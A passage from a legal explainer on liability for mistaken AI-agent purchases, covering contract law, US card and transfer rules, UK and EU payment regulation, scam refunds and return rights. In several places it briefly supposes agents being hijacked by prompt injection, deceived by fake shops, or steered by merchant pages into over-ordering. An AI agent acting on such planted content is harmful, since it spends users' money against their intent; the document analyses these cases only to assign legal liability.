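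The judges looked instead at the programmer's state of mind, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he set it to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had found that neither was true, and the appeal judges agreed. His email showed only what he knew afterwards. If he had noticed the fault on 18 April and let the program run in the hope of a profit, the result could have been different.

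B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, and the court left damages for later. Quoine had caused the problem, but it lost because it reversed trades that it had promised were irreversible.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the reversal. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he found the answer in Boonen's email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, since a mouse chewing through a cable could have had the same effect. A court could still refuse to undo the trades if an innocent third party had since bought the bitcoin. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the coins before Quoine acted, but nobody argued that this prevented a reversal.

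#### Applying the ruling to AI agents

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, as AI agents often don't. AI agents also have no single programmer whose state of mind a court could examine, and the model maker, the company running the shopping service and the user may know nothing about the purchase. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on states of mind to its Model Law but decided to leave the matter to judges.

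The approach works better when applied to the merchant, because an ordinary checkout program is deterministic and has an identifiable designer. A merchant that wrote its product pages to make AI agents order too much would likely lose under the majority's test, but one whose checkout simply accepts any quantity would probably win.

The user with 26 cartridges has a better case than Quoine's customers in one respect. The exchange bought ether for those customers exactly as its designers intended, but the shopping agent got the user's request wrong, so the user can plausibly claim a mistake about the quantity, which is a term of the contract. The difficulty is the merchant's knowledge, and even Mance's test might not solve it. A price 250 times too high has hardly any innocent explanation, but a small office stocking up could order 26 cartridges at the normal price.

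### What an innocent merchant can see

The practical argument for holding users to their agents' orders is that commerce would slow down badly if merchants had to investigate every order. FBT Gibbons describes the position of a merchant that received a valid order through a recognised channel, saw nothing wrong and delivered. On this view, the merchant should not have to pay for confusion between a user and the user's software. This is convincing for the flights booked for the wrong weekend. It also fits the egg purchase described earlier, since a dozen eggs is a normal grocery order.

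The argument that the user should bear the loss because the merchant is innocent is less convincing when the order itself looks wrong. FBT Gibbons points out that a valid login and payment credential may justify processing an order but not leaving the user with the whole loss. The merchant may also have the customer's past orders and know whether the account belongs to a household or a business. If those records make an order for 26 cartridges look absurd, the merchant is not entirely innocent.

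But often no human at the merchant looks at the order, and the majority's approach in *Quoine* gives merchants little reason to start checking. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, academics whom the judges quoted, warned that a test based on what a party knew at the moment of contract would protect anyone who traded through software. The Singapore Court of Appeal answered that the programmer's knowledge counts, and that deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. However, a merchant that has never thought about strange orders is not deliberately ignoring them.

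UNCITRAL's Article 8 goes further because it includes what the merchant could reasonably be expected to have known. A court could decide that a large retailer should run a simple check for quantities far above a customer's usual order, but it might not expect the same of a small shop. This flexibility would leave both kinds of merchant unsure exactly which orders they could safely fill.

The merchant's need for protection also grows with time. If the user reports the mistake before the parcel leaves, cancelling the 25 extra cartridges costs the merchant little more than its expected profit on them, but a later reversal can leave it with a real loss. One of Mance's reasons for allowing the reversal was that nobody had shown any harm to B2C2 or to third parties. The two conditions in Article 8 do not mention harm from a reversal.

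Many of these rules are also all-or-nothing. Under section 10 or the law of mistake, the user is normally bound by either the whole order or none of it, even though they wanted one cartridge and the merchant was happy to sell one for $40. Article 8 may be more flexible because, as UNCITRAL explains, it can stop a party from relying on particular terms as well as on the whole contract. A court could perhaps use it to strike out the "26" and leave a sale of one cartridge.

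## US protection for card and bank payments

Even when a mistaken order binds the user in contract, payment law may let the user recover the money through the bank. In the United States, Regulation E covers consumers' debit cards and electronic bank transfers, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, covers business transfers and wires. If an agent buys 26 ink cartridges instead of one, the user will probably bear the $1,040 cost under all three. The outcome depends much more on which law applies when a thief placed the order or the merchant sent the wrong goods.

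### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, defines this as a transfer that a "person other than the consumer" initiates without "actual authority" and that gives the consumer no benefit. The regulation also protects some prepaid accounts, which can include a wallet that the user loads with money in advance. A wallet that only stores card details is not a prepaid account, so the rules for the card apply.

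*§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, limits the consumer's loss. Suppose a user learns on Monday that a thief has stolen their debit card. The thief spends $200 by the end of Wednesday and another $900 on Thursday.

- If the user tells the bank by Wednesday, within two business days, they lose at most $50.
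- If they wait until Friday, they lose up to $500. The sum would otherwise be $50 plus the later $900, provided the bank shows that earlier notice would have prevented the $900.
- If unauthorised payments appear on a statement and the user doesn't report them within 60 days, there is no cap on the loss from later payments that a report would have prevented.

The bank must allow more time if something like a long hospital stay delayed the user.

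The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* sets the timetable for a claim. The user has 60 days from the relevant statement to report an error, and can do so by phone. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases from merchants, if it puts the disputed money back in the account while it investigates. If it finds no error, it can take the money out again. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the bank has to prove a disputed transfer was authorised.

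A user who paid for the 26 cartridges by debit card could start this procedure, but probably wouldn't win. The list of errors includes an "incorrect" transfer, but the merchant charged the right price for the order it received, and the bank would find that the receipt and the payment matched. The list does not include unwanted, faulty or undelivered goods. So the user would have to show that the payment was unauthorised.

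The obstacle is an exception for a person "who was furnished the access device" by the consumer. An access device is a card, code or other means of getting into the account. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. The consumer is "fully liable" unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. If the user had lent a co-worker their debit card to buy one cartridge and the co-worker had bought 26, the user would bear the whole $1,040.

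This exception applies even when the user gave the agent only partial permission. If a user tells an agent to spend no more than $40 and it spends more, that limit does not reduce what the user owes under Regulation E. Switching the agent off in its own app may not end the exception, which continues until the user notifies the bank.

### Is the agent a "person"?

The exception applies when the consumer gives an access device to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. An AI model is neither, so the consumer could argue that the exception doesn't cover it. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a "person" other than the consumer initiated it. If no such person took part, the consumer made the payment with a tool, and it doesn't count as unauthorised.

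The bank could also argue that the relevant person is the developer, which is usually a company, and that the exception applies because the user gave the developer access to the card. The user would then bear the loss.

To recover the money, the user must argue that the developer made the payment without authority and that the user never gave the developer an access device. Payment tokens might support the second claim, because an access device must be something that "may be used by the consumer" to make transfers, and a token that works only for the agent arguably doesn't qualify. The bank could reply that the user gave the developer access by adding the card to the wallet.

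Even if the user won that argument, they would still have to show they received no benefit. The user wanted one cartridge and now has 26. Returning the other 25 would help, but it is unclear whether a bank or court would still count the one they kept as a benefit. Courts can interpret benefit broadly. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut credit card case in which the cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. The court held that he had benefited and could not claim the use was unauthorised.

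Lawyers disagree about how open the question is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing from the law firm Goodwin, calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" against users who hand over credentials to a "human or AI". The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear whether the exception applies. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that banks may end up covering agents' mistakes. He also asks, not entirely seriously, whether a user could claim that someone tricked them into sharing their card by promising that the agent would never make a particular purchase.

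Goodwin's conclusion is more convincing for an ordinary agent error, because the user bears the loss whether the agent counts as a tool or the developer counts as the person. But Goodwin cites no court decision about an AI agent, and its conclusion is less certain when an attacker is involved.

If a criminal persuades a user to enter their card details into a fake shopping agent, any payment the criminal makes with them is unauthorised, because the CFPB's comments cover access devices obtained through fraud. Prompt injection is harder to classify because the attacker never obtains the card details and the genuine agent sends the payment. The user could argue that the attacker initiated the payment by controlling the agent, while the bank could argue that the developer initiated it using access the user had provided. Neither argument is clearly correct under the regulation.

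### Credit cards

For credit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The cap applies only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. State law determines whether such authority existed.

Apparent authority is a problem for the user with 26 cartridges, because adding a card to an agent's wallet makes the agent look entitled to buy things. The CFPB's comments also make cardholders liable for a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority, until the cardholder tells the issuer to stop accepting that person's purchases. An agent's mistake is therefore no more likely to count as unauthorised on a credit card than on a debit card.

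The user is better off when a thief is involved. If someone without authority orders goods online using only the details printed on a credit card, the issuer cannot charge the cardholder even $50.

Unlike Regulation E, Regulation Z also covers complaints about the purchase itself. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a billing error includes a charge for goods that the consumer did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver "as agreed". This includes goods delivered late, to the wrong address or in the wrong quantity, but not complaints about the quality of goods the consumer has accepted.

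In the example, the agent ordered 26 cartridges and the merchant sent 26, so a claim for the wrong quantity depends on what the user and merchant agreed. That depends on the contract questions discussed earlier, authority and mistake. If the order binds the user, the merchant delivered the agreed quantity, but if it does not, the user can argue that they never agreed to buy 26. The user would have a clear claim if the agent had ordered one cartridge and the merchant had sent 26.

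Refusing the parcel may not help the user. The rule covers goods the consumer has "not accepted", but the CFPB's example is a consumer who refuses goods because they do not comply with the contract. State law determines whether the consumer accepted the goods, and a user who has put several of the cartridges in a printer would find it hard to deny accepting them.

A credit card user can withhold the disputed amount while the dispute continues, and the issuer cannot report them as late in paying it. The user must send written notice within 60 days of the statement, but need not contact the merchant first. The issuer must settle the dispute within two complete billing cycles and no more than 90 days. If it misses the deadline, it generally has to credit the user even if the original complaint was wrong. By contrast, a debit card user's money has already left their account, and they may wait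 10 business days for a temporary refund.

Goodwin expects that some buyers who merely dislike an agent's choice will claim that they never accepted the goods or that the delivery was wrong. An issuer has less reason to contest a doubtful claim when the merchant will bear the cost. But Regulation Z requires a refund only when there was a billing error or the issuer failed to follow the procedure, so disappointment alone does not entitle a buyer to one.

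#### Using a claim against the merchant

If the merchant refuses to resolve a genuine dispute, Regulation Z may also let the user withhold payment from the card issuer and raise most of the claims and defences they have against the merchant. For example, if state law lets the user cancel the order for 26 because the merchant knew it was a mistake, the user can make that argument against the issuer too.

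Four conditions restrict this right:

- The user must first try in good faith to resolve the dispute with the merchant.
- The purchase must cost more than $50.
- The transaction must take place in the user's home state or within 100 miles of their address.
- The user can withhold only what they still owe for the purchase when they first complain to the merchant or issuer.

The distance rule is hard to apply to online shopping because state law determines where the transaction took place. The balance rule favors users who complain early, because they can withhold only what they have not yet paid. If only $400 of the $1,040 remained unpaid, the user could withhold no more than $400, plus any related charges. The distance and price conditions do not apply in some cases, such as when the merchant and issuer are the same company.

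This right does not strengthen a weak claim against the merchant. If the merchant innocently accepted a binding order for 26 cartridges, the user has no defence to raise against the issuer.

### Transfers by businesses

A firm that pays by credit card gets some of the protection that consumers get. The $50 cap applies to business cards unless the issuer provides at least 10 cards for the firm's employees and agrees to different terms with the firm. But the right to raise a merchant dispute against the issuer applies only to consumer credit.

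If the firm's agent pays by bank transfer, Article 4A applies instead. Goodwin describes the states' versions as substantially identical, and Massachusetts's is typical. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4A-202*, a transfer binds a firm that authorised it or is responsible for it under agency law. The transfer can also bind the firm "whether or not authorized" if the bank and firm agreed on a security procedure, such as a password and one-time code. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must prove that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith.

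A court decides whether a procedure is reasonable by considering the size, type and frequency of the firm's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A password might be enough for a small office that sends a few hundred dollars at a time but not for a company that moves millions.

Suppose the office's agent uses the agreed password and code to send $1,040 for 26 cartridges. The transfer comes from the right account with the right credentials, so it passes the bank's checks and the firm must pay. The result would probably be the same if an attacker had hijacked the agent, whereas a consumer could at least argue for the $50 limit. Article 4A has an exception for some security breaches that did not come through the firm's own staff or systems, but the firm would struggle to use it if the attacker controlled its agent.

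The firm can improve its position by giving the bank written instructions, such as not to accept any transfer to an office supplier above $500. If the bank ignored this and sent the $1,040, it could not rely on the security procedure to make the firm pay, but it could still argue that, under agency law, the firm had authorised the transfer.

The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4A-205* deals separately with three kinds of mistake: transfers to the wrong recipient, duplicate transfers, and transfers "in an amount greater than the amount intended by the sender". The cartridge order seems to fit the third kind, since the firm intended to pay $40. But the firm can recover only if it had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, followed that procedure, and can prove that the bank would have caught the mistake by following it too.

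Suppose the bank had agreed to phone the firm before sending more than $500 to any supplier, but failed to call. The firm would owe only the $40 it intended to pay. The bank could try to recover the other $1,000 from the supplier under the law of mistake, but might fail because the supplier had delivered $1,000 worth of ink in return. Without an agreed check for errors, the firm gets no refund under section 4A-205.

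Once the bank reports the payment, the firm must take ordinary care to find such an error and report it within a reasonable time, up to 90 days. Otherwise it may have to compensate the bank for losses caused by the delay. A firm that notices the mistake sooner can try to cancel the transfer. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) allows it to send the request by phone, in writing or electronically, but a phone call alone may not be enough if the firm and bank have a security procedure.

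| How the agent paid | The agent mistakenly orders 26 cartridges | A thief uses stolen payment details | The merchant delivers the wrong goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card | The user probably bears $1,040 | The user loses up to $50 if they report the theft promptly, but more if they delay | Regulation E gives no right to a refund |
| Consumer's credit card | The user probably bears $1,040, unless the order does not bind them | The user loses at most $50, and nothing if the thief used only printed card details online | The user can dispute the charge with the issuer |
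| Firm's bank transfer | The firm bears $1,040, unless the bank skipped an agreed check that would have caught the mistake | The firm usually bears the loss if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure | Article 4A gives no right to a refund |

Card networks promise cardholders more protection than the law requires, including zero liability for unauthorised payments, but that promise doesn't by itself make an agent's mistaken payment unauthorised.

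### Private rules or public ones

In its January 2026 white paper, the Consumer Bankers Association argued that the payments industry should consider filling the gaps with private network rules. Banks, merchants and developers would agree to follow them, as banks and merchants already do with card network rules. The association pointed out that card networks had voluntarily given consumers protections beyond the law because people needed reassurance before they would use cards. It also thought new federal rules were unlikely soon, since the Trump administration wanted AI to develop freely.

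Private rules could bring developers into a system that now consists mainly of banks and merchants. The white paper describes a possible certification scheme that would require agents to meet set standards before connecting to a payment network. The industry could also update such standards faster than Congress could change a statute.

But the history of cards doesn't entirely support leaving the matter to private companies. The white paper also credits a 1978 federal law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. The networks' more generous promises therefore added to rights that consumers already had by law. Consumers may have no such right when an agent makes a mistake.

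Private rules also bind only the companies that join, so they might not cover payments that agents send through cheaper channels outside the card networks. The white paper acknowledges that the companies writing the standards might put their own interests ahead of consumers'. The same concern applies to the association's members, since banks would pay for many agent errors if regulators classed those errors as unauthorised payments.

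Consumer advocates' views are harder to establish. The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America took part in the 2025 meeting behind the white paper, but the association did not say who made which comments, and neither group appears to have published a detailed reply. Participants at the meeting doubted that users could negotiate better terms with developers. They also warned that arbitration clauses often stop people from joining a class action, and few users would pay a lawyer on their own to recover $1,000 spent on ink.

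One participant suggested a dispute system modelled on credit reporting, in which consumers can make a company investigate information they believe is wrong. A similar right could help users obtain the developer's record of what they asked the agent to buy. According to the white paper, the process might be too slow for large numbers of payments and reveal developers' trade secrets. Only a small minority at the meeting favoured new legislation.

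Federal consumer regulators had not issued specific guidance on payment agents when the association published its paper, and neither the CFPB nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) appears to have done so by late 2026. In 2023 the two agencies and others jointly warned that automated systems could break existing laws against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC has since acted against companies that made misleading claims about AI products. A developer that falsely promised its agent would never exceed a budget might face similar action, but the action would not determine whether the user or the bank bears the loss from a particular order.

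Christopher Waller, the Federal Reserve governor who oversees the central bank's payment operations, discussed AI agents in a speech in Miami on 29 September 2026. He said trust in authentication, liability and fraud protection was critical before more autonomous payments become widespread, according to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). PYMNTS's *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026) reports that banks will need another layer of checks beyond proving that the person trying to pay is allowed to.

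PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026) reports that Waller also suggested business purchases may suit AI agents because firms tend to buy under explicit rules. Under Article 4A, a written payment limit can affect who bears the loss, so firms have a reason to share some of those rules with their banks. Regulation E gives consumers no equivalent way to hold a bank to a $40 limit.

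## UK and EU payment rules, scam refunds and the right to withdraw

In the EU and the UK, a bank's duty to refund a payment depends mainly on whether the customer consented to it. The rules come from the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, which the UK copied into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept after leaving the EU. A user whose agent bought 26 ink cartridges instead of one would probably get no more from a European bank than from an American one. But UK banks must refund many payments that customers authorised because a fraudster deceived them, and consumers in both places can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

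### Consent and proof

A payment is authorised only if the customer consented in the form agreed with the bank. Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* explains that customers usually consent when they authenticate, for example by entering a PIN or scanning a fingerprint. It makes no difference whether a person or an AI system filled the basket. A user who scans a fingerprint under the words "26 cartridges, $1,040" has consented, even if they didn't read those words.

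If the customer denies consenting, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment properly and that no technical fault affected it. A record that someone used the card or app does not necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer has up to 13 months to report it. If a thief used a lost or stolen card, the customer may have to bear the first €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK.

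Customers lose this protection if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which means much more than ordinary carelessness. The Council of the EU (2026) gives the example of keeping a card's codes beside it, where anyone could read them.

Banks must also apply strong customer authentication to most electronic payments. The bank must check at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the customer must also see the amount and the payee. If the bank skips a required check, it generally has to refund the customer.

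### Consent given in advance

The authentication rules assume that a person is present. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that none of them explicitly covers authentication by software, but lawyers have suggested ways to fit agents in. David Tilbury, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, says the user could authenticate once and give the agent a token for later payments, or add favourite shops to a list of trusted merchants. Payments to those merchants would need no further check, so if the ink merchant were on the list, the $1,040 order could go through without the user seeing the amount.

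The bank would argue that the user had agreed to treat the agent's token as consent. This argument is strong because consent legally depends on the agreed form, not on what the customer had in mind. Coyle also cites decisions by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms. Those decisions indicate that a customer who gives someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN may have authorised that person's payments.

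The user would argue that permission to buy one cartridge for up to $40 does not cover spending $1,040. That argument is much stronger if the bank had agreed to a $40 limit on the token, because a larger payment would then fall outside the agreed form of consent. If the limit appeared only in a chat with the agent, the bank never agreed to it and could not have enforced it.

Lawyers differ on how uncertain this is. Tilbury says there is no guidance on who is responsible when an agent orders too much. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June 2026 meeting whose participants thought liability was relatively clear for consumers who set a mandate in advance. They discussed an agent that pays £202 when the user's maximum is £200. The cartridge order would be harder to settle because its mandate recorded no quantity.

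#### A refund for an unexpected amount

An older rule, written with payments such as hotel bills and car hire in mind, might help the user more. Article 76 of the directive and its UK equivalent let a customer reclaim an authorised payment initiated by or through the merchant, as card payments are. This applies if the authorisation did not state the exact amount and the payment was more than the customer could reasonably have expected, given factors such as their past spending. The customer has eight weeks to claim.

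A household that usually buys two cartridges a year could hardly have expected to spend $1,040 on ink. The bank could answer that the agent approved an exact amount at checkout, but it would then be treating the agent's approval as the user's consent, which is the point in dispute. The bank could instead rely on the permission the user gave weeks earlier, but that permission didn't specify an exact amount.

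A serious weakness in the argument is that a bank's contract can exclude this refund when the customer gave consent directly to the bank, and many users may set up an agent's token that way. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim involving an AI agent.

#### Payments straight from a bank account

An agent can also pay through a payment initiation service, a regulated company that sends payment orders from a customer's bank account. If such a payment is unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the payment initiation company if that company was responsible. A developer that became a regulated provider of this service could therefore bear the loss, which would give it a direct reason to prevent unauthorised payments.

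These providers must not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of a payment. A user could argue that an agent breaks this rule when it turns a $40 request into a $1,040 order. But the rule assumes that the customer has already decided what to pay and to whom, and people use shopping agents to avoid making those decisions.

### The new EU regulation

The EU is about to replace the directive with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced a political agreement in November 2025. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that member state governments adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the full Parliament should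 vote on 14 December.

Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force (PwC, 2026). If it enters into force in early 2027, banks will have until late 2028 to comply, and the existing rules will continue until then.

Under the agreed text, published by the European Parliament (2026), even strong customer authentication should not by itself necessarily prove that the customer authorised a payment. A bank that suspects fraud or gross negligence will have 15 business days to refund the customer or explain its refusal with evidence. It must first invite the customer to give their account, and it can't treat missing evidence as a point against them if they could not reasonably be expected to have it. This could help a user whose only record of their instructions is a chat window, but it does not oblige the developer to hand over its logs.

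The legislators also recognised that manipulation can undermine a customer's consent to a payment they authorise. But they decided against refunding every such payment because they thought this would cost banks too much and might cause "moral hazard and a reduction in the customer's vigilance". The new right covers consumers deceived by someone posing as their own bank, for example through a faked caller number. The consumer must report the fraud to the bank and the police, and the bank must then refund the whole payment unless it can show that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Payments to a fake shop or to a stranger posing as a relative would not qualify.

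Spending limits may matter more for agents. Customers will be able to limit the amount of each payment, or the total over a period, for each payment method, and the bank will not be allowed to change the limit on its own. If the customer raises the limit through an app or by phone, the new limit takes effect after four hours by default. A limit of €50 per payment would have stopped the cartridge order however the agent interpreted the request. It would also block the user's own purchases above €50 with the same card, so it would work best on a card or account that only the agent uses.

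The regulation leaves most disputes about the purchase itself to the customer and the merchant. Under its rules, an unusual payment order is not automatically grounds to suspect fraud, so a bank would have no clear duty to block payment for a large order of ink.

### Britain's refunds for authorised payments

Since 7 October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to refund victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades someone to send a bank transfer, for example by posing as a builder, a romantic partner or an online seller. The ordinary refund rules don't apply because the victim authorises the payment. The scheme moves losses on authorised payments from customers to payment firms, as a bank refund for agent errors would also have to do.

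The UK scam refund scheme covers bank transfers between UK accounts but not card payments or transfers abroad. Consumers, very small businesses and small charities can claim within 13 months. The sending firm normally has five business days to refund the victim, though it can pause that period while it gathers information. According to Freshfields, the sending and receiving firms share the cost equally, up to a cap of £85,000.

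The sending firm may also deduct an excess of up to £100 per claim, which the victim bears. If a victim sends £1,000 to a fake online shop, the sending firm can refund £900, and the receiving firm then pays the sending firm £450. The receiving firm shares the cost because it holds the fraudster's account and may be able to detect or close it.

A firm can refuse a claim if it can prove the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning from the bank or failing to report the fraud promptly. An ordinary mistake isn't enough. Neither this exception nor the excess applies to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

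#### What happened after the scheme began

The Payment Systems Regulator reported that in the scheme's first nine months, victims recovered about £112 million, or about 88% of the money lost in claims under it. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, put refunds at about 62% of all losses from this kind of fraud in 2023. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the regulator's leaves out losses that the scheme doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad.

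UK Finance counted about 232,000 frauds in 2023 and 186,000 in 2024, while losses fell only slightly, from about £460 million to £451 million. In the first half of 2025, cases were 8% lower than a year earlier, but losses were about 12% higher.

The number of cases would probably have risen if guaranteed refunds had made people much more careless, so the lack of a rise is weak evidence against a large effect. It is weak because the scheme covered only the last 12 weeks of 2024, and many large banks had already been refunding victims under a voluntary code since 2019, so the scheme changed customers' incentives less than it might seem. The £100 excess may also have discouraged people from reporting small losses, which would reduce the number of reported cases without reducing fraud.

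Banks changed their behaviour too. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) notes that they can now delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect this kind of fraud. Better checks by banks could have hidden an increase in customers' carelessness. A comparison with similar customers who had no right to a refund would be more convincing, but the scheme began for everyone on the same day.

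Banks in Ireland have no general duty to refund authorised payments. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reports that customers there bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost to payment fraud in 2025, or about three-quarters. These figures cover more kinds of fraud than the UK scheme does.

### Honest mistakes and deceived agents

The UK scheme would not cover the cartridge order, even if the agent had paid by bank transfer, because it requires a fraudster and the merchant was honest. It also excludes ordinary disputes with genuine sellers, such as a builder who does poor work.

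Suppose instead that a fake shop tricks the agent into paying £1,000 for cartridges that don't exist. Coyle warns that the payment may count as authorised even though the user made no real decision when the agent sent it. The refund scheme might not help either, because it covers people a fraudster has deceived, and this user never saw the fake shop. The user or the bank could then bear a loss caused by software neither of them designed.

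The user could reasonably reply that if the agent is only a tool, as most laws on electronic contracts assume, then deceiving the agent deceives the user. The user also meant to pay for real ink, so the money did not serve the purpose they intended. It would be odd if a bank could treat the agent's order as the user's own but deny that the user was deceived when the agent was.

Gross negligence would be difficult to judge if the agent clicked past a bank's warning, because the user may never have known about it. For its warnings to count, the bank would have to send them to the user's phone, which would bring back some of the interruptions that agents are supposed to remove.

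If a fraudster hijacks the agent through prompt injection, the user could argue that the payment was unauthorised and claim under the ordinary refund rules. If the claim succeeded, the user's bank would bear nearly all of the loss, and the receiving bank would not automatically contribute.

| How the user loses 1,000 pounds or euros by bank transfer | UK rules now | EU regulation, once it applies |
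|---|---|---|
| A thief gets into the account and pays without consent | The bank refunds all but up to £35 | The bank refunds all but up to €50 |
| Someone posing as the user's bank deceives the user | The two firms share a refund of £900 to £1,000 | The bank refunds €1,000 |
| A fake shop deceives the user | The two firms share a refund of £900 to £1,000 | Probably no refund |
| A fake shop deceives the agent | Unclear | Probably no refund |
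| The agent orders too much from an honest shop | Probably no refund | Probably no refund |

Freshfields suggests that regulators might use the UK scheme as a model for fraud involving agents, and warns that banks' total costs could be large because agents can authorise payments quickly. The scheme suits an agent's honest mistakes less well than fraud. Charging half the loss to the ink merchant's bank would achieve little, since that bank served a legitimate business, while the developer would pay nothing. Freshfields recommends that banks consider sharing the risk with developers by contract until the rules are clearer.

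### What the UK authorities have said

The Treasury's consultation, published in July 2026, acknowledges that the Payment Services Regulations predate modern AI and "may not fully facilitate" AI agents. It asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating, but its question about liability mentions only unauthorised payments. It does not propose who should pay when an agent makes an honest mistake.

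The government has also promised to remove the detailed authentication rules from legislation so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main regulator of payment firms, can write more flexible ones. This could make it easier for users to approve an agent's purchases in advance. But a bank that skips a required check currently risks bearing the loss, so relaxing the checks could also reduce users' chances of a refund.

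Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the FCA had, for the first time, named agent payments as an open policy question in a formal priorities document, without changing any rules. In July, according to GoCardless's *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026), the Treasury made agent payments one of five priority areas in its plan for AI in finance. Participants at the Clifford Chance meeting expected the FCA to issue guidance as well.

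They doubted that more disclosure would protect consumers, because people seldom read or understand it. They preferred the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. But some worried that if regulators have authority over only financial firms, those firms will bear the burden of compliance while agent developers remain unregulated.

### Fourteen days to return a purchase

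A consumer who can't get a refund from the bank may still be able to cancel the purchase. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets a consumer who buys goods online from a business withdraw from the contract within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 provide an equivalent right. If the merchant doesn't tell the consumer about the right, the deadline can extend by up to 12 months.

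The right to withdraw suits agent errors well because it applies whether the agent misunderstood the request or the user changed their mind, so the user doesn't have to prove what they asked for. The withdrawal period also begins on delivery, when a user who didn't check the order is likely to notice the 26 cartridges.

To withdraw, the consumer tells the merchant, and then has another 14 days to send the goods back. Since June 2026, businesses selling through a website or app in the EU have had to provide an online withdrawal function. The merchant must refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days of being told, but can wait until it receives the goods or proof that the consumer has sent them. The consumer usually pays the return postage, and must also pay for any loss in value caused by handling the goods more than necessary to inspect them. For example, opening the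 box to look at a cartridge should be fine, but printing with it would go beyond inspection.

Under the 14-day right, the merchant can't charge a restocking fee. If the user returned the 25 spare cartridges, they would pay only the $30 postage, and the merchant would bear the other $150 of the cost. The user would have spent $70 in total on one cartridge. But the directive doesn't expressly let consumers keep part of an order. If the merchant refused a partial return, the user could send back all 26 and buy one again.

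The right to withdraw doesn't apply to many of the purchases that people might delegate to an agent. It excludes food that spoils quickly, goods made to the consumer's specifications, hygiene products sold sealed and since opened, hotel bookings for specific dates, and passenger transport. The family in Wagman's example therefore could not use it to cancel the flights for the wrong weekend or the distant hotel. Consumers can also lose the right to cancel a digital download once it starts, if they agreed to this beforehand, and an agent might give that agreement without the user noticing.

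Businesses don't have the right to withdraw, so a small firm whose agent ordered the 26 cartridges would depend on the merchant's returns policy. The right also doesn't help a consumer who bought from a private seller, or whose merchant has disappeared with the money.

The merchant in the example did nothing wrong, yet it loses $150 because the agent misread the request. The developer, which could have recorded the quantity correctly, pays nothing unless the user or the merchant has a separate claim against it.

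## What card networks, wallets and stablecoin payments provide

Where the law gives the user no refund, private rules may still provide one. Card networks let issuers reverse some payments that no statute requires them to reverse, wallet providers publish their own refund terms, and American Express has promised to cover agents' mistakes. Under most of these arrangements, the user still bears the loss when a merchant correctly delivers the 26 ink cartridges the agent ordered.

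### How a chargeback moves the loss

Suppose the user paid the $1,040 with a Visa or Mastercard credit card and now wants the money back. A chargeback usually runs as follows:

1. The user complains to the issuer, which picks the network's category that best fits the complaint, such as fraud, goods that never arrived, goods not as described, or a double charge. The usual deadline is 120 days, which for some complaints about goods runs from delivery.
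2. The issuer sends the claim through the network, which takes $1,040 from the merchant's bank. That bank takes it from the merchant, normally with a fee on top.
3. The merchant accepts the loss or contests it within a few weeks, sending evidence such as the order record and proof of delivery.
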